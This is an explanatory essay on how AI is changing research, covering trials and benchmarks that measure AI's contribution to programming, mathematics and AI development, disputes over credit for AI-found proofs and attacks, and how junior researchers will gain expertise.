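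It takes far more data to establish replacement than to establish a large uplift. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), about 40 tasks per group are enough to distinguish 40% from 70%. The laboratory would need about 1,250 per group to distinguish 70% from 75%. In the example, 100 tasks per group would show the uplift clearly, but the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

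Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis is the largest collection of experiments comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Across its 106 experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Compared with the better of the two, pairs tended to do worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that involved creating something, though few experiments tested creative tasks. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI than today's, and hardly any resembled frontier research.

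Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind in 2026 for frontier research in security, mathematics or science. The existing measurements support conclusions only about the groups they include.

### Do researchers work faster with AI?

The best-known trial of the first two groups comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2025, it recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

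That result applies to the AI models of early 2025. METR started a larger trial later that year, and by February 2026 its estimates had changed from a slowdown to a speed-up. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers were keeping tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI.

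Timing tasks had also become difficult. A programmer who runs four agents at once and reads email while waiting has no obvious number of hours to enter for each task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* lists automated analysis of agents' transcripts among the alternatives.

Surveys avoid these problems by asking people how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) released in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. METR also found tentative signs in people's public output that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

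OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team willing to make that trade must think agents multiply each person's output by at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This estimate rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade, and people in the 2025 trial misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had based partly on a staff survey, and thought that survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

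Counting output avoids relying on opinion, but it requires deciding what to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this increase and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

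The result depends heavily on his assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In one common kind of economic model, research output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is 40% of the work, eight times as much code yields 8^0.4, or about 2.3 times as much research. If half the new code is padding, useful code has increased only fourfold, which yields 4^0.4, or about 1.7 times as much research. Outsiders can't inspect the code to see which figure is closer.

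All this evidence comes from comparing people with and without AI, and most of it now suggests that AI helps them. We need other evidence to judge how well a model does research alone.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need.

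Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with those in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026). Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows cover narrower types of task.

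| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

Agents did worst on the code that runs a model, even though engineers can test whether that code is correct and fast. Low scores therefore aren't confined to work that requires taste or judgement. Quick feedback let agents work for hours without a person in software security, but it evidently isn't enough for every kind of work.

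The rise from 23% to 46% also combines changes in the agents' ability with changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks writing code to run models. If monitoring makes up a tenth of delegated tasks and coding the rest, the overall success rate is about 30%. If monitoring's share grows to four-tenths, the rate rises to about 47% with no change in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned about this effect.

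The bias could also run the other way. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) described researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's figures sort tasks by length, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

According to the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent examine each session at that stage and decide whether the task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably favours tasks with clear results. TechRadar notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, so some tasks judged successful may not have been.

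The same report comes closest to measuring what people add while an agent is working. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The agent might have completed some of these tasks without help, since researchers may step in to save time or because they have changed their mind about what they want. Researchers also step in more often when a run is going badly, so comparing assisted runs with unassisted ones would make human help look less useful than it is.

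OpenAI's data include a small case of people being replaced. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Researchers who could still ask a colleague increasingly asked an agent instead. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents' answers were as good, but researchers had good reason to go back to their colleagues if they weren't.

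An internal poll suggests the same about assistants. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. The poll was small, measured preference, and took place at the company that makes the model. It also concerned helpers, not the researchers who ask for help, and a company could lose most of its helper jobs while keeping its researcher jobs.

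OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by phase of research, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning accounted for only a tiny share of the text. Researchers seldom ask agents to choose a direction, which is the researcher's own job, so we can learn almost nothing from the success rates about how well agents would do it.

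Staff also told OpenAI where the important ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, they named only people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, researchers who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them said his main idea had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. The researchers were judging their own contributions, so they were probably generous towards people. Even so, one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

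Academic scientists seem to use AI more as an assistant. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of requests, scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The study, which OpenAI staff led, measures usage, so it can't show whether these follow-ups improved the science or whether the model sped it up.

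### Models against skilled people

METR's best-known measurement compares models working alone with people working alone. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR times people on many tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve such as:

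P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

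A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can reliably do three days' work. If b is 1, a value chosen for illustration, the formula gives an 80% chance of success only on tasks of 27/4 hours, or just under seven. Lee (2026) also pointed out in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the estimates already had wide margins of error.

AI results on METR's tasks and OpenAI's also differ widely. Public models complete half of the METR tasks that take people around 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents completed a little under half of the tasks that would take its own researchers two to four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier than a benchmark and that tasks a machine can grade tend to be unusually clear-cut. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from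 June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

Naam is right that METR's horizon doesn't show how long a research task a laboratory can safely hand over. But the two numbers differ for other reasons too. METR timed people on its tasks, whereas OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take. An OpenAI researcher may also give an agent a vague request and expect to clarify it later, in which case OpenAI wouldn't count the task as completed unaided. The slower growth could reflect harder requests as well as weaker progress.

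In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticised an earlier version of the benchmark for using a small and unrepresentative sample of people, many of them METR's peers. The sample matters because someone new to a piece of software takes longer to repair it than its maintainer does, which makes the task, and therefore the model's horizon, look longer. Witkin also listed features of real work that the tasks mostly lacked, such as other agents to coordinate with, scarce resources, and mistakes that can't be undone. METR had already acknowledged these differences.

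For its November update, METR added tasks that a program can't grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and METR reports that models are improving on hard-to-score work as well. But designing useful tests is part of an AI researcher's job, and people were clearly better at it.

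The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also compared the cost of progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time goes into ideas that don't work.

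Six models then started from the same record, each with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of the two oldest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR calls the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement the "expenditure horizon". The model is the better buy only below this budget. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

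Models found small improvements cheaply and then stopped finding more, while people could keep making progress at a fairly steady cost. A laboratory could therefore use a model first and people afterwards, a form of complementarity over time. The result is already dated, though, because the models tested came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. METR also calls its estimate of the cost of human work very uncertain.

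None of METR's comparisons includes people working with the models. In the invented example at the start, METR's method would correctly show the model outscoring the researcher, 75% to 40%. The result would be the same if the two scored 95% working together, and removing the researcher would then be a serious mistake.

### Three companies and three speeds

If AI makes research much faster, the resulting models should improve faster too. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, and several companies now track their progress with it or a similar measure.

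METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal evidence and, according to Infobae, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, which would be roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

The estimate surprised many people who follow the subject. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi adds that the acceleration is much easier to see when the index includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration.

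METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to take METR's reasoning largely on trust. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR's independence still makes the estimate more credible than a company's own announcement would be. METR compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so it had to judge how much of the change was due to AI.

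OpenAI's index gives a smaller figure. According to iXBT, the frontier models it tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's estimate, which starts in late 2024. That is about 17% faster. The two periods overlap, which makes the difference look smaller than it would against a baseline that ended before August 2025.

Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration. In October, Decrypt reported that the laboratory's index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. DeepMind's model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

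A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains. He may have had newer work in mind than the October figures cover. The two statements can also both be true. If each new gain takes twice as much research as the one before, AI that doubles the amount of research will only keep the index rising at its old rate, so a steady rise doesn't show that AI contributes nothing. The October statement deserves more weight because DeepMind gave figures for it.

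More computing power makes the measurements harder to interpret at every company. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had many more computers. TechRadar reports that researchers can now test an experimental tool in a day instead of several. The whole research cycle speeds up much less if they then have to wait for computers or for someone to check the results.

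The evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI has not replaced its researchers. Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic nearly doubled its pace with people still involved throughout. At OpenAI, documented human effort on safety and alignment, its most sensitive area, rose 77% from January to September through new hires and transfers from other work. Neither case proves that the people were necessary, because companies also keep people involved for safety and accountability.

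### How to find out whether the researcher was needed

To find out whether removing the researcher makes the result worse, a laboratory only needs to compare the model alone with the model and a researcher together. It doesn't need a third group of people working without AI. Recruiting that group looks almost impossible, judging by METR's trouble with its second trial, because programmers no longer want to work without AI.

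OpenAI could run this experiment on tasks its staff already delegate. For a random sample, the researcher would write the request as usual, then leave the agent alone until it finished. For the others, the researcher could step in at any time. People who didn't know which group a result came from would judge it. OpenAI's researchers use so many agents that even 1,250 tasks per group should be feasible.

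Such a trial should also record how long the researchers spent. Suppose the model alone solves 75% of tasks, and the pair solves 78% with a researcher spending two hours on each task. Over 100 tasks, researchers would spend 200 hours to gain three more successes, or about 67 hours for each additional success. The pair would be complementary by the definition, but a company might reasonably leave routine tasks to the model and keep its researchers for tasks where failure is expensive.

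Cryptanalysis would suit the experiment even better, because a security game provides an objective test of whether an attack works. Fluri and colleagues have already run the model-alone group on their 191 tasks. They could repeat it with cryptographers giving the model, say, ten minutes of advice per task, and add a group in which people with no training in the subject send the same number of messages. With 191 tasks in each group and success rates around 70%, the experiment would reliably detect only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more. That is enough to test whether a little human help makes a large difference, as they suggest, and whether the help has to come from an expert.

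Choosing a research direction is much harder to test this way. A laboratory can't give 1,250 directions to people and another 1,250 to models, and it may take a year to learn whether a single choice was good. People will probably have to judge that part of the research cycle by track records, which have only just begun for models.

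## Who should get the credit?

We can learn about a person from their track record only if the names on results show who did the work. By autumn 2026, readers could no longer assume that the people named on a paper had the ideas in it. Mathematicians, conferences and AI companies had proposed several conflicting rules for crediting work in which a model had some or all of the ideas.

The rules conflict partly because credit serves several purposes. It rewards people for their effort, records where an idea came from, identifies who has to answer for mistakes, and helps committees decide who gets jobs and prizes. One name serves all four purposes when one person does all the work, but each purpose may call for a different name when a model does part of it.

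### What an author's name is for

Nobody needs to reward a model for working hard, but how hard people work has also become a poor guide to what they achieve. Masullo worked on the Riemann hypothesis for years and made less progress than Alpöge and Claude did in weeks. Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, points out in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that counting papers, citations and prizes made more sense when sophisticated mathematics took people a long time.

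Models also make it harder to trace ideas. Around the start of August, OpenAI released ten mathematical results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented it as new. Another result settled an old question about groups, and its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on these problems for at least a decade, and later corrected the announcement.

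Miller called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was milder, at least about the result on groups. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in their paper, and blamed the company's publicity. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Taking responsibility for correctness doesn't answer the critics' complaint about missing sources, since a correct proof can still omit them.

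Nobody can easily tell whether a model remembered such an argument or worked it out again. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a company search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced an idea, whether or not its model found the idea independently. AGMAI is a nine-member advisory group on mathematics and AI. OpenAI prompted its creation, but the members are unpaid and independent of the company (Hairer, *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, 2026).

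Who is responsible for errors is a separate question from who had the ideas. A model can often fix a mistake that someone points out, but its maker may have withdrawn the model by then, and it has no reputation or job to lose. Credit is also a problem for jobs and prizes, because committees want to know what a candidate will do next. Lance Fortnow, in the post *How Will We Judge?* on the blog Computational Complexity, asks whether departments are now rewarding good prompting and access to the more expensive models.

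### The offer to Buckmaster

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations in September involved all four purposes. OpenAI started its effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster believed the rumours were about his work with Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic but did this project in his spare time.

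Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* gives Buckmaster's account of what followed. He said that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, offered to let him write the paper announcing the full result, provided it acknowledged that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. Under the offer, Alpöge would not be a co-author. Buckmaster refused and made the offer public.

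If this account is right, Buckmaster would have been named as the author of a proof he had not found. He could have checked it, explained it and answered for it, so naming him would have served one purpose of authorship, which is to identify someone responsible for the work. But it would have misled readers about where the ideas came from. Leaving out Alpöge because of his employer would have served no purpose of authorship.

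Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports OpenAI's side. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different. The company said it had not looked at the pair's user data. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but could not rule this out. If the data did help, nobody could cite the contribution, because nobody would know which idea had come from whom.

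### Only people can be authors

The most common rule is that every author must be human. ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, has adopted this rule from another conference, FOCS. STOC, a leading conference in the same field, requires it for 2027. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) goes further and asks that both credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". Sixteen researchers wrote it after a conference in Leiden. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

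The usual justification is accountability. The declaration makes human authors solely responsible for correct arguments and complete, accurate citations, however much of the work software did. If they can't trace an idea to its source, they should say so in the paper.

This is a good reason to keep models off the author list, but not a reason to credit the people on it with the ideas. Someone who only encouraged a model could become the sole author of a theorem it proved. A company can also be accountable in place of individual researchers, since it can correct a paper, pay for an independent check and lose customers if it was careless. OpenAI, for example, has accepted responsibility in its own name.

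Even with a company's promise, a person still needs to understand the argument. AGMAI describes the traditional norm as requiring authors to understand the argument, verify it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. It therefore recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result publish it and give talks about it in the usual way. If nobody understands the result yet, AGMAI asks the company to document how it came about and help pay for the work of understanding it.

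In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman identifies another weakness in the declaration itself. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but usually not the earlier results those depend on. Suppose an AI proof uses a human theorem and cites it. A second AI proof uses the first and cites only that, and a third does the same with the second. The third proof depends on the human theorem but doesn't cite it or any paper that does, even though everyone followed the rules. Human theorems have always disappeared from citations this way, but models could produce the intermediate proofs in weeks instead of decades.

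### Disclosing what the model did

An author list can't show that a model found the key lemma while a person spotted the error in it. Several proposals would therefore have authors describe what the model did, such as searching the literature, looking for counterexamples, repairing a proof or drafting the text. The Leiden Declaration recommends a section on tools and computing resources in every paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* suggests an "AI methodology" paragraph even in papers whose authors used no AI.

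People disagree about how much to disclose. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, thinks a paper should normally describe what the tools did without advertising a particular product, and keep technical details in a separate record. AGMAI wants AI companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. When a company releases many results at once, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had already pointed out in August that OpenAI said each of its ten results cost less than $2,000 but didn't say how often its attempts had failed.

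Fortnow objects to disclosure statements because he expects researchers to word them carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once departments use them to judge researchers. If a statement says that a model "assisted with proof repair", the reader can't tell whether the model corrected a sign error or supplied the missing idea.

Prompts and logs are harder to slant than a summary. Anyone who reads the five messages in the AES project, for example, can see how little mathematics they contain. Even a complete log would omit what a researcher worked out before the chat began, and few people will read thousands of pages of transcript to decide who deserves a promotion. But a sceptical colleague could use the log to check the researcher's account.

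### Subtracting what a model could have done

Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes a way to judge papers without relying on anyone's honesty. The evaluator subtracts every part that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credits the rest. The rest might include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, introducing a new concept or organising a theory, as well as taking responsibility for the mathematics. Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries people much further but doesn't choose the destination.

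The rule has an advantage over disclosure because everyone faces the same baseline. An author gains nothing by hiding the use of a model, and nobody has to guess from the prose whether a model wrote it.

CryptanalysisBench happens to contain a small test of Guo's rule. On AIM2, the core of the AIMer signature scheme, models found one of the two published methods (linearisation) but not the other (elimination). Under the rule, an evaluator in July would have subtracted linearisation and given the discoverers full credit for elimination, which seems about right.

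But whether a model can reproduce a result depends on how many times it is run. Suppose a model finds a certain lemma in one run out of 20. A committee that runs it once has a 5% chance of seeing the lemma, while a committee that runs it 50 times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50). The first committee would probably credit the author and the second probably wouldn't, even though both used the same model to judge the same paper.

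The model's release date matters just as much. A model released next year might find the elimination method, and a committee that used it as the baseline would take away credit the discoverers had already earned. The fair baseline is a model released before the paper and run without web access, because otherwise it may have read the answer. Committees would have to agree on all this and then pay for the runs. That might be feasible for a few important papers, but it is hard to imagine a department doing it for every applicant.

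Guo treats the choice of problem as part of the human contribution. If models learn to choose problems well, consistent evaluators would have to subtract that from the human's credit too, and humans might then get credit only for taking responsibility.

### Does it matter who found it?

András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that research should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. He thinks much of this debate starts from the wrong goal, and asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but kept running experiments by hand because they valued the process. He writes that people can still admire a human proof as they admire handmade things.

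Juhász separates the question of who may compete on a problem from the questions of how to cite ideas and keep confidences. He doesn't want to abolish attribution, and he doesn't excuse OpenAI's conduct. He points out that mathematicians took each other's ideas long before AI, sometimes without realising it, as when someone forgets a conversation and later "independently" rediscovers what the other person said.

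One problem with Juhász's view is the incentives it creates. According to Understanding AI, if everyone behaved as OpenAI did, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish. Juhász replies in effect that they are already careful, and says he always thinks twice before discussing an unfinished project. But a human rival who heard a rumour about Navier–Stokes would have needed months or years to act on it, while OpenAI's agents needed only days. That makes it much riskier to mention an idea at a seminar. If people stop sharing ideas this way, public knowledge will suffer by Juhász's own standard.

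When a result becomes public knowledge is also debatable. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says mathematicians have found it very difficult to learn anything from OpenAI's 166-page proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Juhász's argument assumes a proof that people can read, so he could accept Maynard's criticism and still welcome the result. But then whoever rewrites the proof would contribute much of its public value, and a rule that credits only the discoverer would leave out that contribution.

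### Who would get credit for the HAWK attack

The attack on HAWK is a good test of these rules because Anthropic has published most of the details of who did what. The table lists each contribution to the attack and how it would count under three of the rules.

| Contribution | Who made it | Only people are authors | Disclosure by function | Guo's subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem that a new symmetry would weaken HAWK | Van Gent and Pulles | A citation | A citation | Credit in their own paper, if no standard model could have proved it |
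| Choice of HAWK as the target | Anthropic doesn't say | Counts towards authorship if a person chose | A gap the authors should fill | Credit if a person chose |
| Harness | Researchers | Counts towards authorship | Part of the method | Little, if a model could have written it |
| Finding the symmetry | Claude | No author receives it | Named as the model's main contribution | None for the authors |
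| Checking | Claude and researchers | The authors answer for it | A list of who checked what | Credit for taking responsibility |
| Warning HAWK's designers | Anthropic | Outside authorship | Outside the disclosure | Outside the evaluation |

If only people can be authors, Straznickas and Weis are correctly listed as the paper's authors. They directed and verified the work, and they can answer questions about it. The author list alone would mislead a reader about who found the symmetry, but they correct this in the paper.

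Disclosing who or what did each part of the work is the most accurate way to assign credit. The largest gap in that record is who picked HAWK, which nobody outside Anthropic knows. A researcher deserves some credit for the choice if they saw that the 2025 theorem had left the scheme one step from being broken, but less if they were working down NIST's list of candidates or if the model proposed it.

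Guo's rule shifts most of the human credit to Van Gent and Pulles. Their theorem turned recovering a key into a search for one specific object, which is the kind of decisive reformulation Guo has in mind. Ducas, whose algorithm makes the attack worthwhile, would also get substantial credit. Straznickas and Weis would get credit mainly for taking responsibility, and perhaps for the harness.

Someone who cares most about public knowledge will give the most weight to cryptographers learning of the weakness before anyone had deployed HAWK. That depended on the mathematics, but also on warning the designers and coordinating the release, and none of the other rules gives credit for those two steps. This is a serious omission in security research, where the same discovery can protect users or harm them, depending on what its finders do next.

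No single rule works well for the whole list. The most sensible combination seems to be human authors who take responsibility for the paper, a plain statement of what the model did, and citations to the people whose results made the attack possible. Guo's subtraction is more useful as a question for a hiring committee than as a rule for deciding whose names go on a paper.

### How companies sign their papers

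AI companies' papers on these projects already come close to that combination. Nasr and Carlini signed the AES paper but credit the model with the attack in it. Google DeepMind's paper on FirstProof lists Feng, Jung and colleagues as authors, but in its title the system "tackles" the problems. Such frankness is easier for a company than for a job applicant, because a company that sells models gains from giving them credit.

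OpenAI's October release was much larger. According to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, it contained 722 manuscripts with 372 groups of results, and OpenAI published rules for revising and citing them. In its September 21 announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI had promised to work with the group (AGMAI) on how to review and communicate such results, but said the group would not advise it on how fast to proceed.

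AGMAI collected more than 600 responses from mathematicians before making its recommendations. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, then gave guidance for any that continue. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring that first request and called the release a demonstration of power, not of scholarship. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already warned in a letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* that companies often announce solutions too hastily to cite earlier work. In its statements, OpenAI accepts responsibility for being right and for communicating well, but it doesn't accept that mathematicians should have a say in which problems it attempts.

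Patent law also has a human-only rule. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. Guidance that the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. If that idea came only from the model, there may be no inventor to name and therefore no valid patent. A paper can always list the people who directed the work, but a patent can name them as inventors only if they conceived some of the invention. The issue would hardly arise for the HAWK attack itself, since US law doesn't allow patents on mathematics as such.

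### Testing whether authors understand their work

Conferences and departments have to choose papers and people every year, so they can't wait for agreement about credit. Two recent responses test whether the author understands an idea, which is easier to observe than where the idea came from.

STOC's committee worries that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. For 2027, it limits each author to five submissions, shows reviewers the authors' names, and posts every submission publicly. It dropped anonymity partly because authors should be willing to stand behind their work. Posting the papers discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI models without leaking a confidential manuscript.

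Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the ideas. AI may help with the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but those who do may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. This rule is harsh on good mathematicians who speak badly, and it fits poorly with the committee's assurance that the paper remains the main thing reviewed.

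Even with the limits, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years and slightly above the range the committee had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been more without the new rules. The committee calls the rules experiments, and it won't know whether the videos helped until reviewers have used them.

A group of theory faculty proposes that, when hiring, departments consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. The group also wants departments to test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands those works, for instance in a blackboard talk. Fortnow supports the guidelines and wonders why it took AI to make departments put quality first. Yates similarly wants universities to judge people on their most important contributions.

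The cap removes most of the advantage of using a model to produce 20 papers. It doesn't count older papers, so it favours people whose careers began before July 2026 over those just starting out, unless departments compare candidates only with others at the same career stage.

Neither the video nor the blackboard talk can show who had the idea. A candidate could study a model's proof for a month, explain it well and answer every question. Fortnow notes that recommendation letters might once have shown whose idea it was, but AI now seems to write many of them too. A department that wants a colleague who can teach, supervise students and judge other people's results may be content with a candidate who passes such a test. If it wants to know whether the candidate can find what a model would miss, it will need other evidence, because a finished paper no longer shows this.

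## How will people gain the expertise that checking requires?

A blackboard talk can show which candidates understand a proof, but they first have to learn how. Researchers have usually learned by doing the simpler parts of larger projects. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes a mathematician who got their first paper because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. The older student then mentored them for the rest of the PhD. A model could now do those calculations easily.

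Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, while companies are hiring fewer of the juniors who would succeed them. In *LAIbor Economics* (2026), the economist David Autor asks whether people can gain judgement without "the sweat equity of grunt work".

A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a field has 300 experts, ten retire each year, ten newly trained people replace them, and training takes eight years. If only half as many people start training from now on, the field will still have 300 experts in eight years, because everyone who qualifies before then has already started. After that, it will lose five a year. If the field restores its intake ten years after the decline begins, when 250 experts are left, the number will keep falling for another eight years, to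 210.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

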